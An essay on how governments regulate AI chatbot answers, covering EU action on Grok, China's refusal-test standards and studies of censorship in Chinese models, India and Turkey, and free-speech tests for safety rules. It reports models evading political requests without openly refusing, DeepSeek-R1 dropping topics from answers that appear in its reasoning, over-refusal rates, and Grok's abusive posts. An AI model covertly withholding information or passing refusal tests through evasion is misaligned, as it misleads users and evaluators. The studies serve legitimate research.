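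It is much easier to classify the content than to decide who is responsible for it. A person who published the same claim in France could face a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. But French criminal law normally requires intent, and it may be that nobody at xAI intended or even saw the reply. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could show that managers knew Grok was likely to repeat such claims and let it continue. If they could punish a company for any isolated error, developers would have good reason to make their models avoid discussing the Holocaust at all, which would work against the law's purpose of protecting its memory.

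The Commission used a different law against Grok, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. The DSA doesn't mention language models, but Kuenzler and Schmid explain that it applies when a company builds one into a service the law covers. X is such a service, but a chatbot on its own website may not be. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights and civic discourse. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

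On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Its main concern was sexualised images of real people, including possible child sexual abuse material. The Commission also widened an older inquiry into how X recommends posts to cover the company's switch to a Grok-based system.

The investigation of the images is a safety case by almost any standard. It concerns identifiable victims and the precautions a company took, and the Commission can decide it without judging Grok's politics. The recommendation system could be a more sensitive matter, because changing what it promotes may help one political side.

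According to White & Case, the Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office, which already supervises the makers of general-purpose models, supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The Commission can therefore examine Grok on X under both the AI Act and the DSA. If it acts against illegal content, it can cite a law that defines what is illegal. But if it relies on a risk to "civic discourse", it will have to explain how a lawful political answer caused harm, and a court should be much more sceptical of that explanation.

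## What happens where the state openly prescribes opinions?

Chinese law requires AI services to uphold specified values. A Chinese regulator can therefore object to a political answer without showing that it caused harm, whereas a European regulator would have to show harm if the answer was lawful. China is the most useful example of a state openly prescribing opinions, because the same rules also contain protections that most democracies would recognise.

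### One article, two kinds of mandate

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are the final version of the draft that Sunstein discussed. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to models that companies or universities use only for research.

Article 4 has five parts. The first requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The others cover discrimination; intellectual property and fair competition; other people's health, privacy and reputation; and the service's transparency and accuracy.

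The Communist Party's twelve official core socialist values include democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. Many liberals would accept most of these words, but in China the party decides what they mean. Article 4 also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines "national unity and social stability" or harms the nation's image. Even accurate content, such as an account of a massacre, could harm the nation's image and so be banned.

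This part of Article 4 also bans content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, so even it isn't purely political. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the problem to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

### Registration before launch

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. This criterion concerns influence over the public, whereas California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk identify models by the computing power used to train them.

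Generative AI services in China must complete a process called "filing" before their public launch, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia. Filing therefore works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) counts 1,245 services that had completed national filing by October 31, 2026. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had registered with local offices. Every live application must display the name and number of the model it uses.

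American companies can go through the process too. In November 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Apple had completed filing for its AI service on tablets and laptops.

China has continued to add rules. Special measures for chatbots that imitate human companionship took effect in July 2026, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The digest also reports that the first stage of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That figure alone doesn't show how many cases involved politics rather than fraud or pornography.

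### Turning values into test scores

A developer must decide what the phrase "core socialist values" covers before training a model on it. In February 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 defined what it covers in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China published a national standard with the same figures, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on November 1, 2025, and its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud company.

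Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Type of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | Political and ordinary |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | Mostly ordinary, though its limits are disputed |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | Ordinary |
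| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy, defamation | Mostly ordinary |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | Ordinary |

Only three of the 31 risks are explicitly political: subverting the state and the socialist system, endangering national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or instability. Two more, "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws", are broad enough to cover almost any political opinion that officials dislike. Defamation rules could also protect officials from criticism, depending on how courts apply them.

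Biological weapons aren't on the list by name, although "terrorism" or "national security" could cover them. TC260-003 separately told developers to pay attention to AI that might help create biological or chemical weapons, write malware or copy itself. The 2025 standard omits the chapter that contained this warning. As a result, the safety standard covers harm to the national image more explicitly than help with making biological weapons.

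Developers turn the list into three tests.

| Test | Recommended question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | At least 500 questions covering the 17 risks in the first two groups | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
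| Does the model refuse when it shouldn't? | At least 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The list of risks was a binding part of TC260-003, but in the 2025 standard it is "for reference", as are the question banks and the refusal thresholds. The main text still requires the 90 percent rate for safe answers, measured against the 31 risks. The standard also dropped an instruction to guide models towards "positive" content. Under TC260-003, services were to act against users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets each service set its own limit.

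### The same refusal test for both

The refusal test doesn't distinguish political risks from ordinary ones. Testers put questions about overthrowing the socialist system in the same bank as questions that promote terrorism, and a refusal of either counts the same. A developer can use the same training examples, classifiers and keyword lists to improve the model's refusal of both.

The test combines all the risks into one score, so passing it does not guarantee that a model complies on any particular risk. Suppose a bank has 500 questions, of which the recommended minimum of 20 concern one risk. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would have a refusal rate of 96 percent and would pass. How strictly the test covers each risk therefore depends on how many questions the developer or regulator devotes to it.

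In practice, politics seems to get a large share of the prompts that a model must refuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites press reports that the regulator expects 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts to refuse, both at least ten times the standard's minimums. About half of the prompts to refuse reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If developers gave the 17 risks equal weight, the three openly political ones would account for less than a fifth of these prompts.

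The test for unnecessary refusals stops a model from avoiding every question about China, but it doesn't protect free expression, because the answers must also be safe, and the standard treats an answer that harms the national image as unsafe. A developer's model therefore has to discuss China's political system acceptably rather than stay silent about it, which makes the mandate closer to compelled speech than to a simple ban.

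### What Chinese models refuse

Researchers have found large differences between Chinese and other models, although the size depends on the questions asked. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which is evidence that general differences in quality don't explain it. But Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, and several of the models they tested are now very old.

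Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a stronger design on newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, which made 216 prompts. The versions differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

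| Where the request was set | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution cannot explain the difference. But the American models were also more cautious about China, perhaps because they had learned that activists there face greater risks. A higher refusal rate for one country therefore doesn't prove censorship by itself.

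Liu and colleagues also separated expressing an opinion from organising others around it. Chinese models refused 41.7 percent of requests to express an anti-government opinion, compared with 23.6 percent for a pro-government one. For requests to organise others, the refusal rates were 65.7 percent for anti-government activity and 53.7 percent for pro-government activity. The models therefore refused critics of the government more often than supporters, but they often refused to help supporters organise too. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar concern with collective action, whether it was for or against the government. In American terms, the pattern is partly viewpoint-based and partly a restriction on political organising in general.

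The same study shows why a simple comparison between countries can mislead. Liu and colleagues measured how much more often models refused harmful political requests than equally harmful non-political ones. This gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the Chinese models than for the American models. With only eight models, that difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

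Counting refusals can also miss a lot of censorship. In Chinese, 23 percent of the models' answers to political requests evaded the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. The 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals may encourage such evasion, since an evasive answer can pass a test that counts only refusals.

### What DeepSeek leaves out

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) looked for this subtler kind of censorship. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answer.

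Only 12 topics, or 1.9 percent, produced no answer. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the prompt's keywords. These topics mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

The comparison group had only twenty topics. Even if R1 dropped the keywords 11 percent of the time on every subject, a group that small would show no omissions about one time in ten. But the researchers also found a statistically significant difference in how many keywords carried over from the reasoning to the answer, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

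Their evidence of propaganda is weaker. They fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given, and compared its wording with R1's actual answer. R1's answers used "transparency" and "government" less often, which is consistent with censorship. But R1 also used "dimension" and "core" less often, which may just reflect a difference in style between the two models. The researchers treat extra uses of "innovation" and "enhance" as traces of official language, but those words would also appear in a company's annual report.

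In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This fits the academic findings, but CAISI was not neutral. The White House had told it, in an AI plan published that July, to look for party talking points in Chinese models. The evaluation also required deciding which narratives were misleading, and a government judging a rival's claims has an obvious interest in the result. A more balanced evaluation would also have checked whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government.

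### Training data or deliberate suppression?

A Chinese model can give a party-friendly answer because its training data were one-sided or because someone stopped it from giving a different one. In the 72 cases that Qiu and colleagues identified, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the answers, because the topic appeared in R1's reasoning. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they asked Chinese models to classify political requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four models correctly classified 95.2 percent of the critical requests that involved no organising as criticism rather than mobilisation, but still refused to help with many of them.

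Filters outside the model are easier to detect. Four of Qiu's prompts produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who watched another Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

A state can also influence AI models it doesn't regulate by controlling what people publish in its language. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports on research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's position in Chinese than in English. Because OpenAI and Anthropic had no evident reason to want this, a likelier cause is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state-coordinated media or has survived censorship.

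The two explanations overlap for models made in China. The 2025 standard bars developers from using any source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category based on the first four groups of risks. A website with many articles criticising the party could fail this test, and its harmless articles would then be excluded too. A model might genuinely lack information about an event because somebody deliberately removed the evidence. None of these studies can show how much of a model's behaviour comes from a direct order and how much from a developer's caution.

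### India's advisory

Governments that hold competitive elections have also objected to AI models' answers about their leaders. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer broke India's rules for online platforms.

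On March 1, weeks before a general election, India's technology ministry issued an advisory to platforms. It said their AI must not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. Platforms also had to label output that might be unreliable and get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users.

The ministry presented the advisory as a reminder of platforms' existing duties under Indian law. Its stated aims were ordinary, and the EU's Code of Practice also mentions discrimination and democratic processes. But the advisory did not define bias, and it followed a complaint about one unflattering answer. A company could reasonably conclude that the ministry considered criticism of Modi a form of bias.

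Start-ups and investors objected strongly to the permission requirement, which might have slowed the industry and could have worked like China's filing system. Chandrasekhar said the requirement was aimed at large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement but kept the demands about bias and elections, which were the part most open to political use.

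### Turkey's block on Grok

In July 2025, after xAI changed its instructions, Grok began insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, in vulgar replies to Turkish users. It also praised Hitler that week. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on July 9 a court ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked but left the chatbot itself available.

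The authorities relied on public order and on Turkish laws that make it a crime to insult the president or Atatürk's memory. Insulting the president carries a sentence of up to four years in prison. These laws are viewpoint-based, since they permit praise of the same people. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights had already ruled that a conviction under the law on insulting the president violated freedom of expression, and said that Turkey should change the law.

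Turkey was more candid than India about its reasons, because it named the people it was protecting. Its order was also narrower, since it dealt with particular posts that Grok had already written. Some of those posts were crude abuse with no political argument, and many democracies let an ordinary person sue over abuse. The special protection for a head of state is much harder to defend as a safety measure. It may also lead a developer that wants to avoid another block to stop its model from criticising the president at all.

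### A censor's toolkit?

*Alignment* means making an AI system behave according to human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods are "dual-use", like nuclear physics, because they work for any set of values. A developer that can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also train it to withhold a historical fact.

A developer can control a model at several stages. Filtering the pre-training data is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot easily describe an event missing from that data. Post-training is cheaper, and a developer that uses written principles can change the model's values by editing them. System prompts and output filters are the easiest to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

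They give real examples for all three stages. Chinese companies filter their training data for politically sensitive keywords, and the party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. The refusal datasets show how post-training can serve the same purpose. For the last stage, they cite changes to Grok's system prompt that moved its answers closer to Elon Musk's politics. No government ordered these changes, and in the United States the First Amendment might even protect them.

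This evidence shows that censors use alignment methods, but not how much alignment research has helped them. China was filtering the internet by keyword long before chatbots existed, and, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, it could simply ban models it dislikes. Their warning is more convincing about future improvements. Today's Chinese models refuse to help even some supporters of the government, so the control is crude and fairly easy to notice. A more accurate classifier could let a state permit harmless complaints and suppress only the messages it fears, and fewer users would realise that anything was missing.

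Ball and Hackemann argue against halting work on these methods. Chatbots have been linked to suicides, and criminals or terrorists could misuse a model without safeguards. The danger grows as AI systems act with less human supervision. A better classifier would also help a developer refuse a request for a nerve agent without refusing a chemistry student's questions. Stopping this work would make models less safe and less useful everywhere, while censors could keep using the methods they already have.

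Some libertarians would reply that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that ways around a model's safeguards protect against censorship, much as VPNs let people reach blocked websites. That argument is strong for banned history, but the same workaround would also give access to weapons protocols for pathogens. The argument is weak there because the reader isn't the only one at risk.

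Ball and Hackemann therefore propose that independent auditors see how companies align their models, that researchers build tests for censorship in many countries, and that governments protect competition so that users can switch. These measures would help most in democracies. An auditor can do little when the state wrote the list of forbidden answers, and competition helps less in a country like China, where the regulator can block foreign models and every domestic competitor has to pass the same test.

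## Which proposed tests sort the cases correctly?

Judges, legislators and scholars have proposed at least seven tests for separating acceptable safety rules from attempts to control opinion. Four of the eight cases are clear enough to check these tests against. A good test should classify as acceptable the duties to refuse detailed help with biological weapons, to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to publish a summary of training data. It should classify a duty to uphold "core socialist values" as unacceptable. The other four cases are more disputed, so an unwelcome result on one of them doesn't by itself prove that a test is wrong.

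### What the rule covers

A rule passes the *content neutrality* test if it applies regardless of what a model says. The Supreme Court's majority in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* makes the best argument for the test, which is that officials have fewer ways to suppress ideas when they can't single out subjects. The test works well for a limit on computing power or a duty to protect a model's weights from theft.

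But the weapons duty fails this test because the duty depends on what a user asks about. Even the AI notice and the training-data summary fail, since *NIFLA v. Becerra* treated an order to publish particular information as content-based. A test that groups all of these with "core socialist values" cannot separate safety rules from viewpoint rules.

Under *viewpoint neutrality*, a rule fails only if it treats one side of a question worse than another. Sunstein, the test's best defender for AI, calls the ban on viewpoint discrimination "close to irrebuttable". He would apply the ban even to a law that made a Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives random answers, always approve of the president's decisions. The test works best on "core socialist values", and the weapons duty correctly passes it.

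The viewpoint neutrality test fails for self-harm, because a ban on encouraging self-harm is one-sided. Sunstein mentions a similar problem in a footnote. The state may punish someone who shouts "Destroy this building!" to a mob that is about to do so, without also punishing someone who shouts "Do not destroy this building!" The exception is sensible, since only the first statement endangers the building. But it means that the test also needs a theory of harm.

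### Harms that do not depend on persuasion

The law professor David Strauss proposed the *persuasion principle* in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991). The principle forbids the government to restrict speech because it might persuade people to do something harmful. The government may still restrict speech that causes harm in another way, such as by deceiving people.

The philosopher T.M. Scanlon defended a similar principle in 1972, in *A theory of freedom of expression*. He ruled out restricting speech on the grounds that people will come to hold false beliefs, or that they will do something harmful because the speech convinced them it was worth doing. Scanlon argued that people who see themselves as autonomous could not give a government the authority to protect them from arguments in this way.

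The persuasion principle still lets a state restrict speech that gives people the means to do harm. Scanlon imagined an inventor who finds a way to make nerve gas in an ordinary kitchen. The state may stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, but it may not stop someone from arguing that using nerve gas is justified. The weapons duty requires almost exactly this distinction, and the principle handles this case better than any other.

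Reasons and means sometimes overlap. *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, raises the question of how to classify telling a robber that a certain bank has lax security. The information gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps him rob it. A detailed weapons protocol is much easier to classify.

Self-harm is a harder case for the principle. A chatbot that encourages suicide does harm by convincing a user that death is worth choosing, and under the principle the state may not count that harm as a reason to restrict speech. According to Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*, Strauss thinks the state may punish incitement to imminent lawbreaking because it bypasses rational deliberation, and he lets severe enough consequences override the principle. Either argument could cover a user in crisis.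 But a government could also claim that criticism of the police has severe consequences, so the exception for severe consequences needs a limit.

Scanlon later abandoned the broad version of his theory, and in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011) he called his appeal to autonomy "implausibly broad". A rule that never lets the state cite false beliefs as a reason to restrict speech would threaten even laws against false advertising. He now asks which interests speakers, listeners and the wider public have in a given kind of speech, and whether a particular government power threatens them. A power to suppress false political beliefs would threaten people's interest in making up their own minds, but a power over false advertising may not. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he adds that autonomy is not a helpful concept for this purpose.

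This retreat matters more for answers about products than for political answers. Scanlon still accepts the old principle within public discourse, so both versions would reject a duty to uphold "core socialist values". He also thinks the interests at stake go beyond elections and legislation. For example, a state could not ban the film *Brokeback Mountain* for presenting homosexuality favourably, partly because people have an interest in deciding how to live. The same reasoning would protect many personal conversations with chatbots.

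Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, still draws on Scanlon's 1972 argument, though he notes that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. He defines intolerance as interference, roughly an attempt to coerce or constrain someone. Arguing with people civilly isn't interference, because it leaves the choice to them. On this view, a chatbot that openly argues for higher taxes isn't interfering with its users, so a state that silences it can't claim to be protecting their freedom. Godfrey-Smith admits that interference has vague borders, and covert manipulation by a chatbot would probably fall near them.

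### Facts and settled questions

Another test would let the state require or forbid only verifiable statements of fact. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) notes that autonomy-based theories tend to support limits on deception, because those limits protect the people a speaker would otherwise deceive. *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court's decision on commercial disclosures, is the best legal authority for the test. The AI notice easily passes this test.

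A test that targets falsehood does not cover the weapons duty, since a working protocol is dangerous because it is true. The test can also give the state the kind of general power over false statements that worried several justices in *United States v. Alvarez*, because officials can check many claims about history.

A related test is whether *reasonable people dispute* the position that a rule protects. The European Court of Human Rights came close to adopting it in *Lehideux and Isorni v. France* (1998), which concerned a newspaper advertisement defending Marshal Pétain, the leader of France's wartime Vichy government. The Court ruled for the applicants because historians were still debating the issue. It contrasted that debate with "clearly established historical facts" such as the Holocaust, whose denial the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect. The test therefore handles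 Holocaust denial best.

But somebody has to decide which disputes are reasonable. If objecting is enough to create a dispute, a loud minority can veto almost any rule. If the state decides, it can end a dispute by banning one side. Few people in China openly dispute "core socialist values", partly because doing so is dangerous. The test might therefore accept a mandate to uphold those values because the state has silenced the critics, so it offers little protection against viewpoint control.

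### Duties on process

A law can require a developer to test, document or report certain things, rather than restrict what its model may answer. EU legislators took this approach to the most capable models in Article 55 of the AI Act. This approach suits the training-data summary best, because a developer can comply without changing any of the model's answers.

However, a *process* test would reject the weapons duty as written, because that duty is about output. It can also miss a demand about output that a legislature has written as a procedure. China's standard, for example, describes testing procedures but sets a pass mark for the answers. A duty to "assess and reduce risks to social harmony" could have the same effect without a pass mark, because a cautious developer would guess which answers officials dislike and avoid them.

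### The government's motive

Elena Kagan published the best defence of a *motive* test in 1996. Her *Private Speech, Public Purpose* argues that much of American free speech law is an indirect search for bad government motives. The government may not restrict an idea because officials or the public think it wrong or offensive, or because officials might lose their jobs over it. But it may restrict speech to prevent a harm, such as a riot, that it could also act against if something other than speech had caused it.

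To tell these motives apart, Kagan asks whether the government would have imposed the same restriction on an idea it liked, if that idea caused the same harm. Her example is *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "fighting words" about race, religion or gender, although the city could have banned all fighting words. A wider ban would have stopped more speech, so the Court could not have objected to how much speech the narrower one stopped. Kagan concludes that the Court suspected the city of punishing ideas it disliked. By the same logic, requiring an AI model to refuse to write any threats is less suspect than requiring it to refuse only threats against one party's politicians, even though the broader requirement blocks more answers.

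Kagan rejects Strauss's principle as a description of the law, because courts let the state act against some persuasion, including incitement and criminal solicitation. She thinks the state may restrict speech because it could persuade people, but only with strong justification. Her approach handles the self-harm rule better than Strauss's does, since preventing a death is a legitimate aim even if the death would result from persuasion. A rule that protects national leaders from criticism also clearly fails under her approach.

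Motive is hard to prove, which weakens a motive test. Legislators rarely admit to hostility, may not recognise it in themselves, and can nearly always point to some real harm. If a bill passes by 55 votes to 45, a court would have to know whether at least six supporters would have voted against it had they not been hostile to the idea. Kagan notes that even that count can be misleading, because a single hostile legislator may have brought the bill to a vote. Courts therefore look at the law's wording. They presume a bad motive when a rule singles out content or a viewpoint, much as labour law can make an employer prove that it did not sack someone for union activity.

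Rules with mixed motives are even harder to classify. Supporters of a rule against Holocaust denial may both fear violence against Jews and find denial disgusting. Kagan acknowledges that the two reactions reinforce each other, since people who hate an idea tend to overestimate the harm it does.

### All seven tests on all eight cases

In the table, "pass" means that the rule as written would satisfy the test, and "depends" means that the result depends on how officials define or apply the rule.

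| Rule | Content neutrality | Viewpoint neutrality | Non-persuasive harm | No reasonable dispute | Verifiable fact | Process only | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse bioweapons help | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Say "I am an AI" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Summarise training data | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't encourage self-harm | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends | Fail | Fail | Pass |
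| Don't discriminate | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Fail | Depends |
| Be truth-seeking and neutral | Fail | Depends | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Don't deny the Holocaust | Fail | Fail | Depends | Pass | Pass | Fail | Depends |
| Uphold socialist values | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Three tests get all four clear cases right: viewpoint neutrality, non-persuasive harm and motive. Their results differ on self-harm, where the motive test gives the most sensible answer but relies on the evidence hardest to obtain.

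Requiring a rule to pass every test doesn't work, and neither does requiring it to pass only one. No rule passes all seven, and without content neutrality only the training-data summary would pass the remaining six. If one test were enough, the Holocaust-denial rule would pass, and even "core socialist values" might. A better combination would use each test for the part of the problem it handles well.

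### A test in four stages

The most defensible combination starts with the harm, since a rule without a legitimate one needs no further analysis.

1. **What is the harm?** The state must name a harm that it could act against if speech had not caused it. People holding the wrong opinion is not such a harm.
2. **Does the rule stay the same if the opinion is reversed?** If it doesn't, the state must prove that only one side causes the harm and that an even-handed rule would not prevent it.
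3. **Can someone check compliance without judging opinions?** If not, the legislature should narrow the rule until someone can.
4. **Who decides, and who can appeal?** The people who apply the rule should be independent of the politicians it might help, and both developers and users should be able to challenge a decision in court.

Kagan's account supplies the definition of harm and the idea of reversal. The burden of proof in the second stage comes from combining her presumption with Sunstein's incitement example. Checking compliance matters because a vague rule lets officials reintroduce their own opinions.

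The last stage is necessary because officials can abuse even a neutral rule. Brown describes an argument by the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert against compulsory labels on AI-generated political content. If a label makes people believe a message less, a government has a reason to look for missing labels mainly on messages that embarrass it. This is a good argument for independent enforcement, but not necessarily for abolishing all labels.

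Most of the eight cases are now fairly easy to sort. The weapons duty passes if it covers only material help beyond what a user could easily find, and the AI notice and training-data summary pass if they require only facts. The self-harm rule is one-sided, but encouraging suicide causes harm that telling a user in crisis to stay alive doesn't. The state can therefore justify a rule against encouraging a particular user to die by suicide that still leaves the model free to discuss assisted dying.

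A general duty to be "ideologically neutral" fails at the harm stage if the worry is that slanted answers will change people's opinions. If the worry is that a company lied about its product, a rule against that lie would be enough. A "core socialist values" requirement also fails at the harm stage.

### The discrimination duty

Whether a duty not to discriminate passes depends on what it covers. If a model gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, the harm is a lost job, and the state could act against a human recruiter who caused the same harm. Strauss might object that the score causes harm by persuading an employer. But an employer who sorts applicants by score has delegated part of the decision to the model, and the rejected applicant gets no chance to argue back. If the duty also covers what a model says about women in engineering, the alleged harm is that readers will adopt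 a false or offensive belief, and the rule fails.

Colorado's original law has to be tested by reversal twice, once with the groups reversed and once with the ideas reversed. The core of the law passes the first test, Strauss's version for discrimination law, which Kagan quotes. The law's diversity exception does worse on the second, because an employer that widened its search for reasons other than diversity did not get the same protection. Colorado could have fixed this by exempting every effort to widen an applicant pool, whatever the reason.

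A rule against treating people differently is easy to check, because a turnabout test can compare the scores of men and women. Unintentional unequal impact is harder to judge. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender's model generally can't have equal error rates for both groups and also produce scores that mean the same thing for everyone. Choosing between these goals is a value judgment, so the legislature should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to a regulator or a developer.

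Because Colorado's attorney general is an elected politician, the law needed a clear definition of "historical discrimination" and court review. Rejected applicants should be able to challenge a score, and developers a finding against them.

A narrow duty not to score similar people differently because of race or sex therefore passes all four stages, but a broad command that a model "must not produce discrimination" doesn't, because officials could apply it to opinions.

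### The Holocaust-denial rule

The Holocaust-denial rule is harder to sort because only some of the harms that denial might cause meet the first stage. Violence against Jews and severe distress to survivors do, but a false belief about history does not. American courts, however, give distress little weight. In 1978, for example, a federal appeals court protected the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many survivors lived.

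Chatbots also raise a problem Scanlon did not have to consider in 1972. Someone who reads a Holocaust denier's book knows that a person is making a case, but a pupil who asks a chatbot for help with homework expects ordinary facts. If the developer disavows a false answer, as with Grok's claim about Auschwitz, the answer looks more like a product defect than an opinion. Under Scanlon's later approach, the question is whether correcting it threatens anyone's interest in making up their own mind. Correcting it probably doesn't if people can still find and discuss deniers' arguments. But the state would threaten that interest if it also stopped a developer from deliberately offering a model that made those arguments.

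A ban on Holocaust denial fails the reversal test because it forbids denying the Holocaust but allows affirming it. The state therefore has to prove that denial causes a harm that affirmation doesn't, and that a general ban on inciting hatred would not be enough. Germany, Austria and France can point to their own history of persecution. *Perinçek v. Switzerland* suggests that a state needs this kind of local evidence for each atrocity whose denial it wants to punish. A state would not meet this requirement if it banned denial only of the crimes its government found convenient to acknowledge.

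Compliance with a rule against Holocaust denial is fairly easy to check if the rule covers only flat denial in a model's own voice. The model must still be able to quote deniers, write a novel with one as a character, and discuss historians' estimates of the number of victims. A wider ban on "minimising" the Holocaust would require testers to judge tone and emphasis, which is much closer to judging opinions.

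Courts should decide whether a developer has broken the rule, and historians and other users should be able to complain when a filter blocks legitimate answers. With these limits, some European states could justify the rule, but it would still be a viewpoint mandate, and defending it as an exception would be more honest than calling it neutral. In the United States, the rule would probably be unconstitutional under *R.A.V.* and *Alvarez*.

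### Does every safety rule carry values?

Sceptics can object that the four stages only hide the value judgments better. Someone still has to decide whether a death matters more than a researcher's lost time, and how small a risk of an epidemic is acceptable. The law professor Robert Post, whom Scanlon quotes with approval, wrote that "No First Amendment jurisprudence can proceed in the absence of such value judgments". Leaving public debate alone isn't neutral either, because, as Kagan points out, property law and other ordinary rules already affect who gets to speak.

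Their best evidence is how easily people confuse disapproval with harm. Kagan cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked why feminists campaigned so hard against pornography when, in his view, soap operas and advertisements did more damage to women's equality. He suspected that they found pornography more detestable. Whether or not he was right, the comparison is useful for examining AI rules. A safety standard that lists harm to the national image but omits biological weapons shows what its drafters care about.

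There can still be a line even though all of this is true, because a rule can rest on a value without making a model express that value. The weapons duty assumes that epidemics are bad, but a model that obeys it can still argue that humanity deserves to die out, whereas a model that must uphold "core socialist values" cannot argue against them. People can see this difference in what the model is free to say even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

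The border is still blurred, and the discrimination duty and the Holocaust-denial rule show how much depends on how a rule is drafted, but there are clear cases on both sides. Sceptics who deny this and hold that every rule for a model is equally political would have to accept that a ban on criticising the president is no worse than a ban on explaining how to spread anthrax, and most of them want to say that it is worse.
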